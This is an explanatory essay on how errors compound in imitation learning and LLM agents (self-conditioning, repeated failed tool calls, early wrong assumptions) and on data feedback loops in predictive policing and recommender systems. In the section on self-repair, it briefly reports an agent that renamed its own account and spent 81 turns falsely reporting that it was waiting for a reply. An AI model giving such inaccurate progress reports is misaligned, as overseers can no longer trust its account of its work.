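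The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The demonstrations don't determine a number *a*, which sets how the learner reacts to an error in one particular direction. In one version of the example, an error in that direction has a gain of 1.5 + *a* in the first system and −0.875 + *a* in the second. The first expert uses *a* = −1.5 and the second uses *a* = 0.875, so each has a gain of 0 in its own system and removes the error in one step. A learner that doesn't know which system it is in has to choose a single *a*. The two gains always differ by 2.375, but errors fade only if the gain is between −1 and 1, a range 2 wide, so errors grow in at least one of the systems whatever the learner chooses. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

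In simulations of such a system, the learner's error on held-out expert data fell during training while its error in actual use rose, so it would have seemed to be improving to anyone who checked only the recorded data. Random actions did better over time than any of the learned policies because the system was stable and the random errors did not build up.

The best learned policy used *action chunking*, in which the learner chooses four or eight actions at a time and carries them out without checking the results in between. Simchowitz and colleagues say this worked because the system is stable when nobody reacts to errors. So feedback is harmful when a learner reacts to errors in the wrong way. Policies with more complex randomness also did better than plain imitation. In theory, plain imitation itself does better when the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states.

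If the system itself may be unstable, demonstrations with wide coverage can still keep errors small, as long as the expert's actions stabilise the system. Changing only the policy or algorithm is no longer enough. With narrower demonstrations, the error of any learner that has nothing else to learn from can grow in proportion to 2 to the power *T*, again up to a cap. This worst case requires a system with enough dimensions, and the number needed rises slowly with the horizon. In a one-dimensional example, several strategies could still keep the errors under control.

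### Which assumptions fit language-model agents?

Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so the exponential result for continuous actions doesn't carry over directly. Simchowitz and colleagues say that errors in imitating discrete actions grow at most polynomially with the horizon. This comparison takes the error rate on the expert's data as given, and the chance of finishing a long task without errors can still fall quickly.

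A language model's error rate could still grow exponentially over a limited number of steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every earlier error in the text raises the error rate by a fixed amount. If the rate starts at 0.1% and each error adds 2 percentage points, the average rate reaches 0.7% by step 100. The expected number of errors over those steps is 0.31, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't affect later steps and 4.9 if every step after the first error were wrong. The paper doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and measuring it would take experiments on real models.

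The more favourable theory of Foster and colleagues partly fits language models, which use the same parameters at every step and are initially trained to minimise logarithmic loss. But a model almost certainly can't exactly reproduce the people who wrote its training text, partly because they knew things they didn't write down. An agent also encounters files and tools that no demonstration covered. The results of Rohatgi and Block, which address learners that can't fully match the expert, therefore seem closer to the real situation.

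Developers also train current agents by reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Like DAgger, this exposes the model to the consequences of its own errors, so results about pure imitation probably make agents look worse than they are. But a score for a whole run is less informative than an expert's correction at each step, and the training tasks may not include the kinds of damage that matter in real use.

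An agent's error rate is unlikely to be the same at every step, because deciding which files in a folder to delete is harder than listing them. The assumption that nothing repairs an error is also too strong as a general rule, though theorists still use it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, measures errors so that later tokens can never undo an earlier mistake. That measure suits a text in which every word counts, but not an agent that gets an error message, fixes a typing mistake and carries on.

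Some of an agent's errors do last, either because it never notices them or because nobody can reverse them. The original formula is more useful if *e* stands only for the rate of these lasting errors. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and repairs nine out of ten before they do any harm. Its lasting error rate is then 0.1%, and its chance of a successful run falls to half at step 693, compared with step 69 if it repaired none. If it repaired half of its errors, its chance would fall to half at step 139. Success rates on tasks of different lengths mostly reflect this lasting rate, so an agent can do well on long tasks while making many mistakes.

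## Does one mistake make a language model's next mistake more likely?

At each step, an agent's model receives the transcript of the run so far, including any mistakes in its own earlier outputs. Language models are trained to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a transcript full of mistakes could lead to more of them. Researchers use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more errors when its input contains its own earlier errors. The independence formula from the previous section leaves this effect out.

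A mistake can also do lasting harm without making the model more error-prone. An agent that miscounts a company's orders at step 5, then adds every new order correctly, will report a wrong total for the rest of the run. Correcting the total once would fix the problem. With self-conditioning, the agent would also become more likely to add later orders incorrectly.

### Keeping a running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running sum and reports the new total.

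*Step accuracy* is the share of steps at which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Suppose the correct totals are 10, 15 and 22, and the model reports 10, 16 and 23. Its third step counts as correct because it added 7, as it should have, but the run counts as failed from the second step onward.

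All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. A drop that large requires an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

The decline could come from the growing length of the transcript or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any decline had to come from length. In that case, larger models declined less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to perfect accuracy.

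When the researchers put more wrong answers into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in the largest models. The effect seems to have been stronger in larger models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps them learn from worked examples but hurts their accuracy when the context contains a series of mistakes.

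This is stronger evidence than a finding that errors cluster, because errors also cluster when hard steps come close together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reported that when models track a changing state, an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next. In the paper's model, the error rate also rises with depth when all the earlier steps are correct.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested how a single planted error affects later steps. Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records and numbered each one as it went. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the model's earlier counts. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Every later count was wrong, even though the model added 1 correctly at nearly every step. In the terms of the first section,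 this error had a gain of 1. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to correct counts within two steps.

The same experiment shows why a rising error rate does not prove self-conditioning. The model also had to recognise records it had seen before, and its error rate on this task rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. By then, some of the repeated records were much further back in the transcript, and the model increasingly mistook new records for old ones. Adding a block of irrelevant text before every step made the counter fail in all 20 runs, although the text contained no errors for the model to copy.

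### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. The researchers offer two possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also removes a model's earlier reasoning from the transcript, which may make it reason afresh each turn. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. They did not need to, because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in the transcript and the models could work out the sum again.

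Reasoning helps less when the earlier mistake is a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution, told them to check it, and asked them for a new solution. The table averages the results over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Solved with no draft | Solved after one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
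| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |

Good open models solved these problems only some of the time, so a wrong draft had plenty of room to hurt performance. Even so, the losses for the two strongest models were small. The researchers also compared the structure of solutions to a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Models that had seen a wrong draft wrote solutions closer to it than those they wrote from scratch, even when they were told that the draft was wrong.

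A model's accuracy falls further when the conversation contains more mistakes. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had given them. This cut accuracy on spatial reasoning problems by an average of 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three small models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10–42% after one wrong answer and by 24–62% after five. The researchers picked those wrong answers at random, so the models often repeated mistakes they would have been unlikely to make themselves.

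Reasoning also lets a model complete more steps before it fails. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than six. These figures are now out of date, and they are weak evidence about self-conditioning because a single turn contains no earlier answers.

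*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports a harder test of many sequential steps. The open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls, copying four long numbers from each call to the next. One wrong digit makes the final result wrong. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer. Some were aborted development runs, but counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

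The model succeeded far less often when the software removed its earlier reasoning from its context. Dropping old reasoning may have protected the models in the running-sum task, but here the model was using it as working memory. Its errors also followed a pattern. Seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, and no successful run did.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

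When an agent's tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the transcript so that the model can try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this works in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. He measured the probability that each model assigned to a call that was bound to fail, both before the attempt and after the call and its error message were in the transcript. To make the numbers comparable, he divided the probability among only four candidates: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the failed call's share rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

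To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call. The call's presence in the transcript accounted for 83% of the increase. The models sometimes used the error message, but their tendency to copy the call was much stronger. A longer message with a hint about the right argument made no measurable difference, and a message that quoted the failed call made repetition slightly more likely.

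He then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks with different ways of handling failure.

| After a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Show the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
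| Block the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Blocking repeats clearly reduced them. The smaller reductions from the instruction and the description could be due to chance. None of the methods that acted directly on the repeated text helped the model solve more tasks. In one run, the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result, and it made the same failing call five times in a row. With repeats blocked, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it. The instruction raised the number of tasks solved, but Gumaan leaves open why.

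Deleting the failed attempt did worst because the model always chose the most likely next token, so it wrote the same call again when given the same context. A clean restart might do much better with some randomness in the model's choices. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) recommends a clean restart, based on a mathematical model in which a failed attempt left in the context raises the error rate of the next attempt. When that mathematical model is fitted to results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the estimated error rate per step is 7.1 times as high after a failure.

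That figure is probably much too high. If attempts were independent, 98.6% of the problems should have had a success within three tries, but only 81.2% did, and Yang infers the figure from this shortfall. The same shortfall would appear even if context had no effect, as long as slightly under a fifth of the problems were too hard for the agent.

Gumaan's results may not apply to the agents that people use for serious work. Larger models in each family had a weaker tendency to repeat, and he tested none close to the size of a frontier model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives a rough indication of how often recent models repeat commands. In the first 40 steps of long runs, 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands repeated an earlier command, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these repeats must be harmless, such as running a test again after changing the code.

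### Early assumptions in conversation

A language model's wrong guess early in a conversation can persist even after the user provides facts that refute it. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one example, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour. If the model answers at this point, its answer will be three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the right answer five hours.

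Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% when models got the whole instruction at the start to 65% when they got the same information in pieces. With the information in pieces, the models tended to make assumptions about missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it too much. Their best conversations were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst widened a lot. We would expect this if the result depends on whether the model happens to guess wrong early.

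Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation. They blame a gap between what the user means and what the model understands, rather than a lack of ability, and report that a method for closing this gap recovers much of the loss. They may well be right about how the wrong guess arises, but their account doesn't explain why models hold on to it. Unclear requests can't be the whole reason, because Nam and colleagues' questions were complete from the start.

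### Do agents notice and repair their own errors?

The evidence on real runs is discouraging, though it comes only from failed runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using Claude as the annotator. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the error.

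This can last for many turns. In one case from the study, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These figures come only from failed runs, so they are not recovery rates. They leave out runs in which the agent caught its mistake and finished the task. Calculating a recovery rate would require counting all serious errors, including those in successful runs.

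A model can also notice an error and still fail to correct it. On problems from one mathematics competition, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B solved 52% from scratch and 18% after seeing a wrong draft. When it correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it still solved only 29%. Training it to start over after finding an error raised this to 53%. The gains were smaller on two other sets of problems, accuracy fell on a fourth, and the model became worse at using correct drafts. Nam and colleagues similarly found that training on planted mistakes made models much better at ignoring them, but did not reliably help the models correct their own wrong answers over several attempts.

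Pointing out the exact mistake seems to help. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback but often succeeded once they knew where the error was. This would explain why a correct count rescued all of Serval's runs, while a warning that the whole draft was wrong did much less for the models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

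### From artificial tasks to real ones

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from more realistic tests. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping), and 48% on ALFWorld (a household simulation). To get these figures, they read notes on each failure and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach, so the true shares could be much lower.

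In real work, carrying a wrong result forward may matter more than becoming more likely to make new mistakes. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, classed between 52% and 69% of models' failures as specific to long tasks. In the largest group of these, the model did the current step correctly but used a wrong result from an earlier step, as Serval's model did when it kept adding 1 to a wrong count.

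The size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose an agent normally makes an error in 1% of its steps. Without self-conditioning, it would average one more error in the 100 steps after its first. If the first error raised its error rate by about a fifth, as a wrong draft did for GPT-5 on competition problems, it would average 1.2. Under Yang's estimate, it would average 7.1. The smaller increase looks closer to the truth for strong reasoning models, but none of these studies altered the history of a current frontier agent in the middle of real work.

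Errors are probably close to independent when a model reasons afresh at each step from inputs that are still correct, as in the running sum. One error makes another more likely when the model retries something that has just failed or builds on its own earlier answer. Real agents constantly do both. They also get test results and error messages that the artificial tasks mostly lacked, so the drops in accuracy measured in those tasks don't reliably predict how often a real agent will fail. The model could always recompute the running sum from the original words, whereas an agent that has deleted the wrong files may no longer have the originals.

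## What happens when a system learns from data its own decisions produced?

An agent's mistake can affect its next step within seconds, because the mistake stays in the transcript. A system that only gives advice can have a similar problem over days or months, if its developers retrain it on records that its advice helped to create. Police discover drug deals mainly where they patrol, banks see repayment records only for the applicants they lent to, and employers see the work of only the people they hired. A model trained on such records learns little about the cases it advised against.

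Human review doesn't break this kind of loop. Even if a commander checks every patrol map and officers carry out every patrol, the next version of the model will still have no data from streets nobody visited. Each recommendation may look sensible given the records, so the commander sees no obvious mistake to reject.

A system's decisions can make its data inaccurate, or they can change what the data measure. Police may record more crime in one district only because they spend more time there. In the first section's example, the bank's records are accurate, but its high interest rate has pushed some borrowers into default. Better statistics can correct the police record, but they can't help the bank unless it also finds out how many defaults its own interest rates caused.

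### How chance can decide where police go

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of software that uses crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. The imaginary city has two districts, A and B, and one officer. An urn represents the crime records, with a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day goes as follows.

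1. Someone draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the district of that colour.
2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. If not, the urn stays as it was.

Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in either district. If it is in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the officer now goes to A with probability two thirds. After two recorded crimes, the chance of a patrol in A is 25%, 50% or 75%, and all three are equally likely.

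The share of patrols that go to A eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. In a fifth of such cities, one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols, although the districts are identical. If the officer instead chose a district by tossing a coin every day, the record would converge on the correct, even split.

With a longer history, luck matters less but the result is no more accurate. The long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. Ensign and colleagues used data from Oakland, California, where the two regions with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If both regions had the same crime rate from then on, the first would almost certainly keep between 58% and 65% of the patrols. The old record, whether or not it was ever right, would determine the new one. In the first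 section's terms, the imbalance has a gain of 1 because on average it neither grows nor shrinks.

### What if one district has more crime?

When the crime rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, a split proportional to those rates would send 52% of patrols to B, but in the urn model B's share is certain to approach 100%.

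That result applies to a process that runs forever, and it doesn't show how quickly B's share grows. B's count grows roughly as the 1.1th power of A's count, because 11% is 1.1 times 10%. If the districts start with equal counts and chance plays no part, B's share reaches 90% only after A's count has grown about 3.5 billion-fold, so no police force would see this happen. With crime rates this close, early luck and the old record would matter far more than the difference between the rates.

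Patrols concentrate faster if the gap in crime rates between regions is wider or if the system discards old records. PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used, gave more weight to recent crimes. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for the two Oakland regions, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending all patrols to that region.

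Crimes that the public reports enter the record no matter where the officer is, so they weaken the loop. The table shows district B's long-run share of patrols, calculated from the model's equations, for different weights on public reports.

| Weight of public reports | Crime rates 10% and 11% | Crime rates 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 91% |
| 50% | 54% | 73% |
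| 100% (correct share) | 52% | 67% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove the distortion completely, but the table shows that reports remove most of it when the districts are similar, even with a weight of only 10%. However, people in the model report crime at the rate it occurs, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting varies by area and type of crime.

Their remedy is to discount the crimes police find in a district in proportion to how often the system sends them there. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. It then counts 10% of the crimes found in A over 90% of days, and 90% of the crimes found in B over the remaining 10% of days. If the districts have equal crime rates, the system counts the same number of crimes in each.

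The corrected urn converged on the right split in the Oakland simulations. Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to the data going into PredPol's algorithm. The split between regions, which varied wildly across 300 simulated years without the filter, still fluctuated with it, but around the correct value. The filter assumes that an hour of patrolling is equally likely to uncover a given crime in either district. If officers search people more aggressively in A, discounting by patrol time leaves that bias in the data.

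### Evidence from Oakland and Los Angeles

The best-known study of this loop is also a simulation. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's 2010 drug-crime records. The algorithm, which comes from earthquake research, treats each recorded crime as a shock that temporarily raises the risk of more crime in the same place. In those records, West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had 200 times more drug arrests than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016).

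According to The Markup's (2021) summary, the algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Yet surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. This finding doesn't depend on a loop, because an algorithm that repeats a skewed record will produce skewed patrols the first time it runs. Lum and Isaac added a loop by assuming that police would find additional crime in the places they targeted. The algorithm then recommended those places more and more.

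Critics could question the estimates of where drug use occurs, but Lum and Isaac's organisation, HRDAG, argues in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop doesn't depend on them, since even representative data become unrepresentative once police follow the algorithm. This is right if patrols uncover additional crime and those discoveries go back into the data. The simulation assumed both, and no officer ever patrolled from these maps.

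In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed what happened when officers did use such maps. In a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm that Lum and Isaac later studied drew the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst drew them on the others. The officers didn't know which map they had.

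The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analysts' maps. On the algorithm's days, total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on those days, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. In two divisions, the number of arrests per recorded crime was similar for both maps. In the third, the rate was 8.5% with the algorithm and 14.9% with the analysts.

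Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for caution, but the random assignment makes this good evidence on a narrow question. Giving officers the algorithm's map for a day instead of an analyst's probably doesn't change the racial mix of arrests much. This doesn't show that either map was fair, because the analysts may have had the same biases as the algorithm. The Markup points out that the founders argued their software was no worse than people.

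The trial is much weaker evidence about a loop, because it chose between maps at random each day within each division. A loop builds up over many days, and crimes recorded on one kind of day could influence later maps of both kinds. A gradual drift would therefore affect both groups and largely disappear from the comparison. To detect it, researchers would have to keep some divisions on the algorithm for many months, keep others off it, and compare how their patrols changed.

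The trial's data also made a runaway loop unlikely. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. For these crimes the loop may even correct itself, because patrols can deter thieves. With the algorithm's maps, crime fell by 7.4% at the average amount of patrol time. A place with more patrols would then record fewer burglaries, and later maps would send fewer officers there. For drug offences, by contrast, more patrols tend to produce more records.

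The Oakland and Los Angeles results are therefore compatible. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if such a system uses arrests, or crimes that police have discretion to pursue. Arrests inside the boxes doubled, so if those arrests had gone back into the algorithm, the boxes would have looked more dangerous.

### Why a click is poor evidence of preference

Recommender systems choose the films, products or posts that a platform shows each user. People can click only on what they see, and they click more on items near the top of a list. If the platform treats every click as a sign of preference, its next model will overrate whatever the last one recommended. A film the system never showed will look unpopular because nobody clicked on it.

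*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this loop with 100 users whose tastes never change. In every round, each user chooses one item, weighing its appeal against its position in the list. An item in tenth place needs about six times the appeal of the top item to be chosen over it. The paper compares four common types of recommender with a random list and with an ideal one based on users' true preferences.

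In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and followed its users for 50 more. In the other, they started training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. In both, they measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above its level under the ideal recommender and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap exceeded that level for all four recommenders and kept growing.

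Some overlap is good, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. But the excess overlap didn't bring users a matching increase in value, and the users who got the least value tended to be the ones whose choices converged the most. These may be people with unusual tastes, whom a model trained on everybody's clicks fits poorly. The two versions also differed in how much data each recommender started with, so retraining may not explain the whole difference.

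Because the simulated users' tastes were fixed, only their choices became more alike. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens if recommendations also change people's interests in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In the simplest version of their model, a user's interest in an item follows the first section's rule for errors, with each showing of the item counting as one step. If the gain is above 1, the interest keeps becoming more extreme as long as the system keeps showing the item.

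They then simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100. Each click, or failure to click, slightly shifted the user's interest in that item. After 5,000 steps, interests had moved furthest under a recommender that knew which items would shift them fastest. They had moved second furthest under one that knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the favourites. Two learning algorithms that sometimes tried less certain items shifted interests more slowly, and random recommendations shifted them most slowly. Under every recommender except the random one, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

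The recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's interests drove them to extremes faster than the algorithms that had to learn them. It made no prediction errors, so improving its accuracy could not have helped. But the simulation assumes that interests reinforce themselves, so it can only show how a recommender speeds this up or slows it down. People also get bored, and if seeing more of something reduces a user's interest in it, the gain can be below 1. In the same model, the interest then settles at a stable level. Jiang and colleagues note that nobody can observe interests directly, which makes it hard to tell which case is more common.

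### What recommendations do to real users

Experiments on political videos have mostly found small effects. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to separate users' choices from YouTube's recommendations. They selected 125 real people's viewing histories, including those of many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos. One then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three only followed recommendations.

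On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The accounts' viewing did not become more extreme over time. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. So the effect of old viewing fades within a single account, as it would with a gain below 1.

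The real people's viewing histories are an imperfect comparison, because earlier recommendations had probably influenced them. The study also covers only YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, and it compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The study is still strong evidence against the idea that the recommender of that period steadily pulled typical viewers towards extreme videos.

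Chaney and Stewart, who had helped show in simulation how the loop could work, later helped test recommendations on people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a platform that resembled YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Some received balanced recommendations, with two videos from each side. Others received slanted ones, with three of the four videos taking the same side as the one they had just watched.

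With the slanted lists, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with the balanced lists, and conservatives chose conservative videos 12 points more often. People choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the slanted lists contained more such videos. Attitudes barely changed, and the few significant changes were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the platform, so the experiments can't rule out effects that take months to appear.

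These results cast doubt on fears of mass radicalisation but support the worry about clicks. People clicked on more one-sided videos because they saw more of them, but their opinions barely changed. A model trained on those clicks would recommend videos as if its users had become more partisan.

A newer experiment found larger and more lasting effects on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not significantly change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other side.

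Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts users follow. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Earlier studies that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram also found no political effects, but such a test can miss changes that are already part of the system's state, such as which accounts a user follows.

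The two groups on X were not identical, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and these people may be easier to influence. None of the experiments compared a recommender retrained on clicks on its own recommendations with one that was not. They mainly measured political content and opinions, whereas Chaney and colleagues simulated whether people's choices become too similar. There is fairly good evidence that recommenders have small short-term effects on opinions, but it is of little use for judging whether they make people's choices of films or music more alike than their tastes are.

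### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single predictor if the gain of the retraining loop is below 1. Their upper bound on the gain is proportional to ε, a measure of how much the data change when the predictor changes.

Retraining converges faster the further the gain is below 1. Removing 99% of the initial distance takes seven rounds with a gain of 0.5 and 44 rounds with a gain of 0.9. At that higher gain, a recommender retrained daily would need about six weeks, but a bank that retrains its model once a year would need 44 years, during which the economy and its customers would change for other reasons.

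Convergence also doesn't make the predictions harmless. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin adapts easily to the bank. Suppose 70% of a group of applicants would default at the interest rate the bank sets for a predicted risk of 50%. Each 10 percentage points of predicted risk above 50% raises the rate enough to add 2 points to the share who default. The bank's first model predicts 70%, so 74% default. The second predicts 74%, so 74.8% default. The gain is 0.2, and the predictions soon settle at 75%.

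At that point exactly 75% of the group default, so the model looks perfectly accurate. But 5 of those 75 percentage points come from the interest rates that its predictions led to. Retraining can't reveal this, because each new model is fitted only to the defaults that occurred under the last one.

If the bank optimised accuracy while taking its own influence into account, its score would improve but more customers would default. In this example, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 83%. It overstates the risk, but it also raises the default rate to 77%, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are more certain. Accuracy is therefore the wrong target when predictions affect people, unless the bank also counts the cost of the defaults it causes.

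Retraining can also settle on an inaccurate predictor. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable predictor lies within a certain distance of the most accurate one, but that distance can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges for any gain below 1. If the gain is between 0.5 and 1, retraining converges on the predictor with the highest possible loss, taking into account the predictor's own effect on the data.

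Retraining is guaranteed to converge only under strict assumptions about the loss function and the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) lists these assumptions and states that the guarantee is lost if any of them fails. One is that the loss function curves upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount, which is not true of the neural networks behind most large recommenders. Perdomo and colleagues give an example without this curvature in which retraining flips between two extremes forever, however weakly the data respond to the predictor. Real systems may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

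Another assumption is that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. The experiment on X suggests that this is often false. A chronological feed showed different posts to people who had previously used the algorithmic feed, because they now followed different accounts. If a system has lasting effects on its users or the world, going back to an earlier version doesn't bring back the earlier data.

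### What do exploration and reweighting cost?

A system can learn about the cases it would otherwise skip by making some of its decisions at random, which is called *exploration*. A film platform might fill one slot in twenty with a random film, or a police force might choose some patrols at random. These decisions give a fair sample of what the system has been missing, but on average they are worse than the ones it could have made.

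How much harm exploration does depends on the decision. If a recommender shows a user a dull film, the user can scroll past it. But a bank that explores has to lend to people it expects to default, and some of them will end up in serious debt. Small differences also take a lot of exploration to detect. By a standard calculation, reliably telling a district with a crime rate of 10% from one with a rate of 11% would take nearly 15,000 random patrols in each. If only 5% of one officer's patrols were random, completing them would take about 1,600 years.

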